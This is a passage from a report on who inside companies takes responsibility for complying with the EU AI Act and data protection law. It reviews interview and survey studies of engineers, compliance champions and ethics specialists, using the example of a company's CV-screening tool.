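These examples don't show how common false certification is for AI, because the researchers do not report how many participants had seen anyone lie, and some of the examples concerned ISO 27001, an information security standard. Companies may still have good reason to reward compliance, since without the bonus people might have even less reason to do work that several departments would like to avoid. It would probably be better to base the reward on something harder to fake, such as whether an independent reviewer can repeat the data check and get the same result.

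Clear responsibility doesn't guarantee a good decision either. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that analysts presented leaders with options that involved trade-offs between bias and profit, and that the leaders chose mainly based on their financial targets. If B's managers release the tool despite a warning about older applicants, the right people were given the duty and decided not to meet it. A better list of who does what would make it easier to find out who made that decision, but might not change it.

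### After the release

Six months later, B retrains the tool on new CVs. The earlier check of applicants' ages does not cover the new data, so somebody has to repeat it.

Some of Wang and Groth's participants said that people treated compliance as a one-time hurdle. One of the legal and compliance staff said that once lawyers had approved a first design, some teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until a big review was due. The engineers might describe this differently. But small changes can easily escape notice. Adding a data source may create a new risk of unfairness or require a different legal justification, and tools that track model versions record the change without showing its legal consequences.

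Documents also go out of date. Eleven of the fifteen people in McCormack and colleagues' study described difficulty keeping them current, particularly where data and models changed often. People saw updating them as tedious administrative work and did not want to do it. They then lost time asking colleagues what the data meant, so poor upkeep caused problems even when no audit was due.

This step is probably the easiest to leave without an owner, because there is no launch date by which the company must choose one, and the people who did the original work may have moved to another project. One of McCormack and colleagues' participants had a more encouraging experience with the GDPR, which was a big project to implement but afterwards needed only regular monitoring and training. AI systems may need more attention than that if companies retrain them every few weeks.

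### Specialists without authority

In some organisations, one person follows the duty through every step. This person, called a compliance champion, is a member of a technical team who takes on compliance questions alongside ordinary work. The champions Wang and Groth heard about had heavy workloads and spent considerable time turning regulatory guidance into steps engineers could follow. Earlier research they cite found that champions usually lack resources and formal authority. A champion at B could explain why the age check matters, but could not make the product owner schedule it before a new feature.

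Companies pay their champions a salary but may not recognise their work on data quality and compliance. Participants said that performance evaluations and project schedules rarely took this work into account. A champion who spends a week preventing a problem has less to show for it than a colleague who spends that week on a new feature.

This problem is older than the AI Act. In 2019, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues wrote about "ethics owners", technology company employees whose job was to handle ethical questions about their companies' products. Citing that study, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies sometimes told practitioners to react to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, instead of actively looking for harmful biases. In other early studies, fairness checks often depended on individual advocates, and some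 developers found biases by chance or started an assessment after a casual conversation at work.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people working on responsible AI in industry, a broad field that includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025, and interviews were the most common method. Awareness has grown over this period. In studies from before 2023, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, whereas practitioners in later studies usually had, even if it was not their job. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they felt the industry had started to take AI ethics more seriously.

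Companies have also created specialist roles, including responsible-AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation. That at least makes the work visible, though it could create the same incentives as the certification bonuses.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often do not prioritise responsible-AI work over other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams, insecure jobs and evaluations they had to fit into someone else's schedule. Some burned out, and others said colleagues avoided the field because other work had more resources.

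The figure of 120 counts papers, not companies, and doesn't measure how badly any company neglects the work. Many of the people interviewed were doing responsible-AI work themselves, and most specialists would like more staff and time. But different researchers kept hearing the same complaint from 2019 to 2025, even as awareness and the number of specialist jobs grew. It seems companies can learn to care about a subject, and even hire people for it, without letting those people delay a product.

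Legal compliance may fare better than responsible AI in general because breaking the law carries penalties. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite regulation to persuade their leaders to pay for the work. Most of Wang and Groth's participants also said that outside pressure, such as audits and the fear of fines, drove their actions. But the same participants described rebuilding evidence at the last minute, so the threat of a fine may mainly produce effort shortly before an audit.

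More authority would not solve everything, because translating between law and engineering is a difficult skill. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, engineers often lacked the training to explain fairness test results to managers and compliance staff, and people with backgrounds in law or ethics had trouble turning policies into instructions engineers could use. If B promoted its champion to a senior compliance role, it would still need someone on the team who understood both law and engineering.

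### Which professions companies hire

Job advertisements give some idea of whom employers want for this work. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analysed 1,143 advertisements for privacy jobs in the United States, collected from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. Privacy jobs are relevant because many companies have added AI to the duties of their privacy staff. The researchers cite a 2024 industry survey in which 55% of privacy departments were directly responsible for AI governance.

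The most common title was privacy counsel, with 59 advertisements, followed by privacy analyst with 48 and privacy officer with 33. Another 23 advertisements were for privacy attorneys and similar roles, bringing the total for lawyers to 82, nearly three times the 28 for privacy engineers. No single profession dominated, however, and some jobs with non-technical titles included technical duties, such as assessing how a system affects privacy.

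Employers seem to want people who can help different teams understand each other. The job advertisements mentioned communication 1,030 times and collaboration 856 times, while only 96 advertisements listed Python, the main programming language for machine learning.

Just over half of the advertisements mentioned artificial intelligence, but this is a loose measure, since a company might mention AI only because it sells it. The 68 job titles that included "AI" are better evidence. Some described existing roles with an extra duty, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". The advertisements mentioned a certificate in AI governance only 16 times, compared with 373 times for the most common privacy certificate, so most employers were not yet asking for formal AI credentials.

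These advertisements show what employers asked for, not whom they hired or what the new employees did. Yener and colleagues searched only for privacy-related jobs, so they can't tell whether AI governance is becoming a separate profession. Their search would also have missed most advertisements for data scientists, including any that made checking the training data part of the job.

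## What engineers say about whose job compliance is

The advertisements show whom employers look for, but engineers may have a different idea of who should do the work. Companies often shift responsibility for privacy compliance to technical staff because those staff implement the requirements, according to *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), a study of how developers look up privacy rules. A developer can therefore have a compliance task without thinking of compliance as part of the job.

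There seems to be no large survey of engineers on whether complying with the AI Act is their job. The closest evidence is about privacy, where engineers' employers already have legal duties, and ethics, where the obligation may not be legal.

### Privacy

Engineers disclaimed responsibility for privacy long before the AI Act, as Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich recount in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2019). In 2003, Langheinrich and Lahlou reported that systems engineers rarely saw themselves as responsible for protecting privacy. Some felt it was "not up to them", and some thought it could wait because they were only building prototypes. In 2011, Szekely published a survey of 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands. Most thought they were not responsible for ensuring that the systems they helped to develop or run were legal, and saw this as a matter for managers or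 clients. Of the findings in this area, Szekely's is probably the closest to compliance, because it concerns whether a system is legal.

Bednar and colleagues interviewed four senior systems engineers and two heads of academic software groups at an IT conference. The questions included "Who is responsible for ethical issues in system design?" and "How do you see your own responsibility?" Two of the six said they were responsible for building privacy protections into their systems, but both said elsewhere in their interviews that they were not. Three felt partly responsible.

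The researchers also counted 30 comments about responsibility. Interviewees accepted it in seven, accepted part of it in nine, rejected it in three, and pointed to someone else, such as the user, the company or a colleague, in 11. One interviewee described giving client companies the code and all the rights to it, "so we get rid of everything".

Bednar and colleagues see an inner conflict in these contradictions, but some of them may reflect different meanings of "responsible". One of the two who accepted responsibility also said "we are not responsible for the product". Someone can be responsible for building a privacy feature without having to answer for the whole product.

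The paper also gives results from an online survey of 124 engineers, which Spiekermann, Korunovska and Langheinrich reported in full in *Inside the Organization* (2018). Of these engineers, 63% felt responsible for privacy engineering, and Bednar and colleagues describe the other 37% as having dismissed their responsibility.

That description is probably too strong. Respondents rated the statement that privacy-friendliness was not their responsibility, and on average they mildly disagreed (3.63, apparently on a five-point scale). The 37% seems to be everyone who did not disagree, which would include people who chose the middle of the scale. On a related question, about whether employers expected engineers to consider privacy, the researchers describe the remaining 38% as working for employers "without clear or even negative privacy norms". If the 37% is a similar mixture, the share who firmly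 rejected responsibility was smaller.

The sample could have biased the result in either direction. The engineers came from the mailing list of the same conference, 62% worked in research-related settings, and almost a quarter were PhD students. Some interviewees thought privacy mattered less in research than in a company that makes money from data, so product engineers might have accepted more responsibility. But the survey took 38 minutes on average, and people who spend that long answering questions about privacy may care about it more than their colleagues.

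Engineers in management positions, including independent coders who manage themselves, reported more responsibility than the others. The difference barely reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence on its own. A real difference is plausible, though, since managers have more say over what their teams build.

### Ethics

For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. The companies ranged from firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six said it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but that their AI development practices did not do so.

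Most of the questions did not use the word "ethics" and dealt with practical matters, such as whether the company could trace a decision to the person who made it. Five of the six developers were concerned that their systems could cause harm, and most could name something their company had done about it. Even so, Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that developers passed the main responsibility to the users. The developers felt they had taken the precautions they could, and that the user, such as a doctor, then had to make an informed decision based on the data.

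At company B, this would mean expecting C's recruiters to notice when the CV-screening tool ranks people badly. That is partly reasonable, since the AI Act requires C to oversee the tool. But the developers in the study also thought users would gain little from technical details about the system. A recruiter who doesn't know why the tool ranked someone last would struggle to correct it, and B would still have its own duties as the provider.

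The interviewee who worked on healthcare AI took responsibility more personally than the others and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. This person also said that strict regulation led the company to think about ethics "even less", because the requirements were already clear. That remark is hard to reconcile with Vakkuri and colleagues' conclusion that regulation raises developers' awareness of ethical issues. The attitude may still be good for compliance, because someone who treats the legal requirements as a given part of the product will probably implement them, whether or not they think about the reasons.

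A related case study, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), found that developers considered it their professional responsibility to make software free of errors. They could also think of ways their systems might affect people badly, but they had no means of dealing with these. They counted only physical harm as relevant and thought none of their systems could cause it. For example, they would probably not have worried about a CV-screening tool that ranked older applicants too low unless somebody had reported the ranking as a bug.

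Developers' answers about responsibility can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *2018 developer survey results live* (2018), a summary of a survey by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that only "tiny fractions" of developers thought they had no obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code. But when the same survey asked who was responsible for code with an unethical purpose, 57.5% chose upper management, 22% the person who came up with the idea, and just under 20% the developer who wrote it, according to Computer Weekly.

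This survey supports both the claim that nearly all developers accept an ethical obligation and the claim that four fifths of them deny responsibility, because one question was about what developers should do beforehand and the other was about blame. The three shares add up to about 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one answer and could not say that managers and programmers shared the blame.

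### Data protection duties in 2024

Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) asked about specific legal duties in a more recent survey, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*. Their 185 respondents worked on machine-learning products in 24 EU countries and included data labellers and product managers as well as engineers and data scientists. Two of the researchers, Wang and Groth, also carried out the fourteen interviews about data quality described earlier.

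The researchers sent the survey to contacts at more than 50 organisations in November 2024, asked them to forward it, and posted it in online communities, so it is hard to say whom the sample represents. Nearly 30% of respondents worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, which the researchers consider too many. To encourage honest answers, they kept the survey anonymous and did not ask whether anyone had complied with the law.

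They did ask which "regulatory aspects of personal data processing" people were familiar with, and which of these they felt responsible for implementing. They report that people felt most responsible for the integrity and confidentiality of personal data (43%), which means protecting it from loss, tampering and unauthorised access, and for consent management (40%), which means obtaining and tracking people's permission to use their data. Only people familiar with an aspect answered whether they felt responsible for it.

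These are duties under data protection law, and a team could take them seriously while ignoring the AI Act. The survey also took place three years before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply.

### Contact with lawyers

Respondents who worked with legal teams felt responsible for 2.40 aspects on average, compared with 1.26 for those who did not. Wang and colleagues call such collaboration "transformative" and recommend giving every machine-learning project a named legal contact. This would be cheap and might well help, but the survey does not show that contact with lawyers makes people feel responsible for compliance.

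The task could instead lead to the contact with lawyers. If B's product owner asks a data scientist to record applicants' consent, the data scientist will probably have to talk to the lawyers about it.

The employer could also be the cause of both. People in healthcare reported engaging with 4.5 aspects on average, compared with 1.8 in manufacturing, and engagement was higher in larger companies. A hospital supplier is likely to have more lawyers and give its engineers more privacy work than a small manufacturer. Comparing people with similar jobs in similar companies would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues considered their sample too small to divide so finely.

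Another problem is that respondents could claim responsibility only for aspects they knew, and those who worked with legal teams knew roughly twice as many (an average of 3.81, compared with 1.94). If both sets of averages cover the same people, respondents who worked with legal teams claimed about 63% of the aspects they knew, and the others claimed about 65%. So those who worked with legal teams were no more likely to regard an aspect they knew as their own responsibility.

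*Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which 30 developers worked on a programming task. One group had access to privacy experts, another received only a prompt to think about privacy, and a control group received neither. The prompt and the experts made the solutions only slightly more compliant, and developers were reluctant to contact the experts.

This is some evidence that a named legal contact may not help much. However, the researchers studied whether the software complied, not whether the developers felt responsible for it, and a laboratory task cannot reproduce months of working with the same lawyer. A company could learn more by giving legal contacts to some randomly chosen teams first and asking all its teams about their responsibilities before and after.

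### What "40% feel responsible" means

The 40% of practitioners who feel responsible for consent management are a share of only part of the survey sample, so a headline giving that figure alone would be misleading. Of the 185 respondents, 148 worked in teams that process personal data. The results on responsibility cover 127 people, apparently those familiar with at least one aspect.

Forty percent of 127 is about 51 people. But only the 57% of the 148 who were familiar with consent management, about 84 people, could have said they felt responsible for it. The 51 would then be a clear majority of those who answered the question.

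The paper's wording could also mean that the 40% is a share of those 84, in which case only about 34 people felt responsible. The table shows the share under both readings, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Group used as the denominator | Size | Share if 51 felt responsible | Share if 34 felt responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People familiar with consent management | 84 | 61% | 40% |
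| People familiar with at least one aspect | 127 | 40% | 27% |
| People in teams that process personal data | 148 | 34% | 23% |
| All respondents | 185 | 28% | 18% |

The same survey could therefore support a headline figure from 18% to 61%. The higher column is probably right, because respondents on average claimed nearly two thirds of the aspects they knew, which is much closer to 61% than to 40%. This is only a rough check, since the averages cover every aspect, not just consent management.

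The best denominator depends on the question. The 84 people who were familiar with consent management are the best group for measuring whether people accept a duty once they know about it. The 148 are better for measuring how many people in the relevant teams see the duty as theirs, although this treats everyone who did not recognise the term as not feeling responsible, and a developer who has never heard of "consent management" may have built the consent form. Using all 185 makes the least sense because 37 of them are on teams that may have no consent to manage.

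A low percentage is also not necessarily a bad sign. If B has ten people on its team, it does not need all ten to manage applicants' consent, and it might be worse off if they all thought it was their job and each assumed the others were doing it. The number of teams where nobody claims the task matters more. Measuring this would require surveying whole teams, whereas Wang and colleagues surveyed individuals.

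### Readiness for the AI Act

The survey by Lai and colleagues covers the AI Act but had only fifteen respondents. The researchers combined answers to several questions into indices from 0 to 100. Requirements engineers scored 60 for readiness for the Act, compared with 38 for people in other roles. The engineers also reported a lower compliance burden, 30 compared with 50.

Requirements engineers could plausibly find the Act easier to deal with, because turning vague demands into testable ones is already their job. But companies that employ requirements engineers may also be better organised in general, and the indices partly describe the organisation, not the person answering. The smaller group has at most seven of the fifteen people, so one or two unusual answers could have a large effect.

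Lai and colleagues treat the differences as descriptive. They did no significance tests and call the indices "heuristic summaries rather than validated measurement scales".

Readiness is also different from perceived responsibility. An engineer might rate the company as ready because another department handles the Act. A low readiness score doesn't mean that respondents consider the Act unimportant. Those working in high-risk contexts tended to rate it as more important than the others did, but they scored 40 for readiness, compared with 60 for the rest, perhaps because they had a better idea of how much work remained.

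### How common the disclaiming is

Only a minority of engineers seem to refuse responsibility for privacy outright. In the survey that Bednar and colleagues cite, the share was at most 37%, and probably lower. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, most people who knew about consent management probably accepted some responsibility for it.

Szekely's survey is the main exception, because a majority of its respondents said they were not responsible for whether their systems were legal. Engineers may accept privacy as a goal more readily than they accept a duty to ensure legality. If so, the privacy surveys underestimate how many would say that AI compliance is someone else's job. But Szekely's results are fifteen years old and predate the GDPR. Awareness of responsible AI has since grown and is higher among European practitioners, as Deng and colleagues found. The best guess is that a substantial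 minority of engineers would say today that they are not responsible for AI compliance. It could be a majority, and no existing survey is good enough to rule that out.

Managers seem to disclaim responsibility less often than other engineers. The healthcare developer's more personal attitude suggests that people whose systems could physically hurt someone may also disclaim it less often, but this evidence comes from one person. The non-technical staff whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed also tended to pass responsibility on, so engineers are not unusual in doing so.

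Many engineers accept the parts of compliance that look like engineering, such as fixing errors and securing data, but leave it to others to decide whether the product as a whole is lawful. An engineer at B with this attitude would repair the CV-screening tool's log if it crashed, but might never ask whether the log recorded the events that the AI Act requires.

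## Why engineers place compliance outside their own work

An engineer might repair a broken log without asking what the law requires it to contain because they work on only one part of a larger system and see the rest as other people's responsibility. They might also think legal questions are for the lawyers. Or they might already suspect that something is wrong but have no realistic way to pursue it.

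Researchers have found some evidence for all of these explanations. Most of it comes from interviews about ethics, not legal compliance, and the justifications people give in interviews may not be the real reasons for their behaviour.

### Working on one part of a system

Since the 1970s, programmers have built large systems out of modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. At company B, the engineer who builds the screen that lists applicants needs to know what the ranking model outputs, but not how the model calculates it.

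In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; final version in *Big Data & Society*, 2023), Widder and Nafus argue that this way of working also affects what engineers feel responsible for. They interviewed 27 people with AI expertise, all but one of them men, in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants included machine-learning engineers, researchers and project managers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects.

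The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they thought dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team. They assigned that job to different people depending on where they themselves worked in the chain from research to finished product.

People who made general-purpose tools, far upstream, felt that their work had too many possible uses for them to worry about any one. An academic who had developed a way to optimise machine-learning models said his only concern about the project was the general ways people can abuse machine learning. Another explanation was an analogy: "somebody bought my pipe making equipment, and made the barrel of guns." The speaker had not made the gun, and so did not know how to stop the harm.

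An engineer in the middle of the chain had built machine-translation demos from open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had written it. He also did not think biased translations were his job to fix, since the demos were meant to show off performance and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He thought the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility.

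A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry knew quite well who used the product. But he welcomed programme managers as a buffer between the engineers and the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Widder (2023) argues in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that people find it harder to feel responsible for a system when they lack the knowledge to judge whether it is ethical. They need to know where its data came from and how others will use it, but modular work spreads this knowledge across many people.

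That fits the pipe maker better than the technical lead, who had more relevant knowledge than most and still preferred to stay out of it. Widder and Nafus acknowledge that even people downstream pass responsibility on. They treat modularity as a belief about what good engineers do, as well as a way of organising code. This makes their explanation more realistic but harder to test, because one could attribute the belief to almost any engineer who disclaims responsibility.

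Comparing engineers who build parts with engineers who build whole products would be a better test. If both groups disclaimed compliance equally often, modular work would probably not be the main cause. The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied is slight evidence that it isn't, since its developers built their own product and still found the formal risk process disconnected from their work.

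Companies also divide compliance paperwork between roles. One of Widder and Nafus's participants, a user experience researcher, said that completing the ethics assessment "was not my role", although he thought that someone who talked to customers might do it better than an engineer. An engineer who filled in a privacy questionnaire struggled with questions about storage security, which the IT department handled. Some teams gave such forms to contractors, who presumably knew even less about the system. An engineer who sees compliance forms handled this way could reasonably conclude that the company does not regard them as engineering work.

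*Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) reports a milder attitude among 21 practitioners interviewed in Australia, seven each from private companies, the public sector and universities. They worked on systems such as government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. They assigned responsibility to the powerful organisations that set a project's terms, to users, and to AI systems that develop beyond their makers' control, but kept a limited share for themselves.

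Orr and Davis deliberately did not define ethics for the participants, so one person may have had biased data in mind and another the decision to build a weapon. An engineer could consistently accept responsibility for the data but not for the weapon. Both studies suggest that engineers disagree with the people who write ethics guidelines about how much harm an individual engineer can be expected to deal with, rather than simply denying that harm matters.

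### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus think the guidelines are partly at fault. Ethics checklists often assume that whoever fills them in can see and control the whole system, which is rarely true. They suggest using located accountability instead, an idea that Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and work, set out in 2002. On this view, people should answer for what they can see and influence from their own position, including their relationships with those who work before and after them in the chain.

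The translation engineer, for example, could not have known about every service that would use his demos, but he could have told the next engineer which languages he had tested and what errors he had noticed.

Widder and Nafus propose three ways to put the idea into practice. Two use model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails.

| Approach | What would change | Main drawbacks |
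|---|---|---|
| Work within the modules | Managers define which ethical tasks belong to developers, sales, legal and other staff, and each adds what they know to a model card that travels with the model | Regulators and journalists have to deal with any serious harm that does not fit into a module |
| Strengthen the connections between them | Customers ask suppliers harder questions, contracts support the answers, and companies discuss incidents openly | Harmful uses become more difficult but remain possible, and the people harmed have no guaranteed say |
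| Reject modularity | Developers build software for a specific setting, together with everyone it will affect | Development is slower, has no standard process and is hard to expand to many customers |

Widder and Nafus did not test these proposals. In their example of rejecting modularity, a team met weekly for 19 months and biweekly for another six to create a patient intake form with community health workers in North Carolina. Few companies would hold that many meetings for a CV-screening tool.

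Defining the tasks more clearly is the most practical option for legal compliance, and managers could start without changing how anyone writes code. But it would not have helped the pipe maker much, since nobody can write a task list for unforeseen uses.

Another participant's team, in a similar position, removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn face detection (finding a face in an image) into face recognition (identifying whose face it is). Anyone determined enough could still train a recognition model, but the engineers had made one harmful use harder without controlling what customers did. The pipe maker seems to have overlooked this option.

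AI coding agents could make modularity matter more, because engineers may now understand less of even their own modules. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) proposes research on whether developers become less likely to notice ethical issues when they work with such agents, and whether phrases like "the agent decided" shift perceived responsibility away from the companies that sell and deploy the agents. Experiments could answer both questions fairly cheaply.

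### Treating the law as the lawyers' subject

Legal compliance is difficult partly because engineers and lawyers use rules differently. A law can leave courts to decide what a word like "appropriate" means, but code has to do something definite every time it runs.

*Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2024 meeting of 78 people from universities, government and industry, funded by the US National Science Foundation. Drawing on earlier research about developers, participants discussed how developers' ignorance of their obligations, or confusion about them, causes many compliance problems. One reason they gave is that people see compliance problems as "purely legal issues" rather than engineering problems.

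Participants also pointed out that there is no "code court" to decide whether an implementation of a rule is correct. Suppose an engineer at B has to choose how far the share of over-50s in the training data may differ from their share among applicants. The choice is partly a legal judgement, and an authority might not rule on it until long after B has sold the tool. The engineer would understandably prefer the legal department to choose.

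An engineer may not notice that there is a legal question. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a cache, a temporary store that speeds up a system, keeps data for 72 hours after deletion. The developer sees this as a technical trade-off rather than a decision about users' privacy. If B's tool had such a cache, a rejected applicant might ask B to delete their CV and be told it was gone while the cache still held it. B's lawyers could spot the problem immediately if they knew about the cache, but they would have little reason to ask about it.

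This example illustrates a theoretical argument, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. The workshop report is a summary of discussions, not a study of developers. Most participants were already interested in accountability, and many invitations went to researchers with grants from the same programme. The report is therefore better evidence of what specialists think has gone wrong than of what a typical engineer believes.

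Translating the law into familiar language helps, but engineers who understand a rule may still not want the work. At the startup, the developers had a list of requirements written for them, and they still accepted some and resisted others, depending largely on whether they saw a benefit. In the laboratory study of 30 developers, those who could ask privacy experts were reluctant to do so.

The problem may also shrink with time. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's participants brought up privacy laws or similar structures in their industry or company. Widder and Nafus think the GDPR and well-known scandals over biased AI gave developers a shared way to talk about privacy and bias at work. The AI Act could do the same for logging and human oversight once companies have worked under the high-risk rules for a few years.

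This may happen more slowly in small companies. According to Albiston and colleagues, large companies can afford privacy teams that build their own compliance tools, while smaller ones "simply ignore compliance requirements". That is surely too sweeping, but an engineer at a company with no privacy team or lawyer may have nobody to translate the requirements.

### Knowing the risks without the power to act

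Engineers might also disclaim responsibility for compliance because they have learned from experience that they can't change anything. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*.

Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. The researchers used grounded theory, a method in which they build an explanation out of the interviews instead of testing one that they chose beforehand. They report that the pattern held for all participants, regardless of experience, specialism or type of company. The engineers had ethical concerns and often wanted to work responsibly, but five things stopped their awareness from affecting the result:

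- Engineers who worked on lower layers of the technology were far from the people who would use it.
- Companies handed ethical questions over to tools and checkboxes.
- Leaders rewarded speed more than rigour.
- Commercial pressure wore down people's ethical motivation over time.
- Companies asked engineers for ethical judgements that they had no training to make.

One participant thought all the concerns were valid but said that "none of them get raised". The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that many engineers described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. In it, Vlasceanu says that raising concerns "costs you professionally". She and her colleagues call the result "compliance theatre", which is close to what this report calls performative compliance.

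Widder and Nafus give essentially the same explanation, distance from users, so the two studies support each other on that point. They differ on how engineers see their own responsibility. The pipe maker did not think stopping the harm was part of the job, whereas the Manchester engineers seem to have thought that somebody ought to act but that they personally could not. More authority would help the Manchester engineers, but the pipe maker might not use it, so a company would need to respond differently to each.

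*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) also finds that people clearly notice problems and then leave them to others in the development chain. It reports that whether practitioners acted on an ethical judgement depended on their authority, resources and professional responsibilities, and on their organisation's priorities. Some reached a judgement but lacked the conditions to act on it.

Even specialists in AI ethics can lack the authority to get problems fixed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied people who promote ethics inside technology companies and found that they took on great personal risk when they raised issues, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. A summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that colleagues often consulted ethics teams too close to a launch, and that the teams could not require important fixes. If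 ethics specialists can't delay a product, an ordinary engineer has little reason to expect more success.

The Manchester interviews can't show how common the problem is among engineers, and the researchers plan a larger survey to find out. People also have an obvious reason to tell an interviewer that they cared but their employer stopped them. The survey could check this by asking for specific cases, such as which safeguard the engineer proposed, to whom, and what happened next. If most of the engineers had never proposed anything, it would look more like they had assumed they lacked power than found it out by trying. They might still be right, since people can learn from what happened to a colleague.

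Some engineers have more power than they think, or use it quietly. One of Widder and Nafus's participants worked on a project to track the movements of garment workers. She noticed from the videos that the workers were there from six in the morning until nine at night, and that the system would mark them as doing nothing when they took a break. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Orr and Davis mention a more public case from 2018, in which 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on drone technology for the Pentagon and the project halted. They call it an anomaly. That seems fair, because few companies depend on their engineers' goodwill as much as Google did then.

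The Manchester researchers conclude that more ethics training for engineers will not fix the problem, but there is evidence that training makes some difference. In an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, researchers describe a survey of more than 500 working engineers. Those with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely than the others to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have taken action.

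These engineers did not all work on AI, and the survey does not prove that the training caused the difference. People who study ethics may already care more about it, and training in recognising ethical issues may also make them more likely to describe a problem as one. But if engineers had no power, training should make no difference to whether they act. Training plausibly helps when the company gives engineers some freedom to act, and mostly frustrates them when it doesn't.

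### Deadlines and rewards for speed

Lack of time is the most ordinary explanation and probably affects nearly everyone. One engineer told Widder and Nafus, "I don't have time allocated during my normal week" to think about responsible AI. Another participant said the company was so focused on growth that ethical AI was not a big concern. A third worried that raising ethics with every customer would create a bottleneck when the company was already losing customers.

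*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, describes a similar pattern at the level of organisations. Companies had visible ethics structures, but these had limited authority over strategic decisions made under pressure. Incentives and priorities that favoured speed had much the same effect as an order to ignore ethics would have had.

Deadlines explain why engineers leave compliance work undone better than they explain why engineers think it isn't their job. Someone who was merely busy would say that compliance was their job and they hadn't got round to it. Engineers are short of time for fixing bugs too, yet the developers in *Implementing Ethics in AI* regarded error-free software as their professional responsibility.

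The two may be connected, however. The engineer without allocated time also said that responsible AI was not part of the work that "someone would tell me from the top to worry about". He seems to have inferred his job from what his managers gave him time to do, which is a sensible way to read a vague job description. A manager who announces that compliance is everyone's responsibility but leaves the schedule unchanged is therefore giving engineers conflicting messages, and they will probably follow the schedule.

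A company could test whether deadlines lead engineers to see compliance as someone else's job. It could give some teams a fixed amount of time for compliance each month, and later ask all its engineers whose job it is. If the teams given time answered the same way as the others, deadlines would be a less likely cause.

### Whether engineers should own compliance

Some people want to make engineers much more responsible for the AI they build. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, argues that harmful AI comes from engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or have orders not to. Sharma would require a licence to build commercial AI products and have engineers develop technical and ethical standards and police themselves. Medicine, civil engineering and mechanical engineering work roughly this way.

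A licence could address engineers' lack of power as well as their lack of knowledge. An engineer at B who refused to release a tool without a working log could say that releasing it would put their licence at risk, and any licensed replacement would have the same reason to refuse. This is the proposal's main attraction, and Sharma explicitly wants to move control over AI system design from companies to engineers. The proposal would need new laws, though, and a licensed engineer who makes a component would still not know whether others would use it to build something harmful.

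Without such a change, engineers have some good reasons to resist. Legal interpretation is a specialised skill, and a confident wrong answer can be worse than none. If an engineer at C decides that retraining B's tool is not a substantial modification, C may become a provider without preparing for it. One of Widder and Nafus's participants, who worked on body-scanning technology, was confused that an ethics assessment included questions about the broader product and business as well as the model. Widder and Nafus interpret this as a reluctance to overstep his authority, which seems like good judgement.

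Dividing labour is also efficient. Even Widder and Nafus, who criticise how companies do it, accept that having everyone do everything would be poor project management. An engineer who spends a week reading the AI Act has a week less to work on the tool's accuracy, which the Act requires.

The most serious objection is that responsibility without authority invites scapegoating. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) applies the idea to the common advice that every AI agent should have a named human owner. The owner may be an employee who signed off on a system they did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop.

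Something similar could happen to an engineer whom B named as the owner of compliance for its tool. The AI Act would not make the engineer liable, but B could still dismiss them after a fine. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a paper on military and surveillance uses of AI, similarly argues that researchers often lack the institutional capacity to influence how others deploy their work, so making them more aware of the danger does not give them control over it.

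### What only engineers can do

Leaving compliance to lawyers is a problem because they can't build a log and usually can't tell whether one works. Piernot and Ana Jankov observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain an automated decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. Inside a company, too, the people who have to answer for a decision may depend on records that only an engineer can create.

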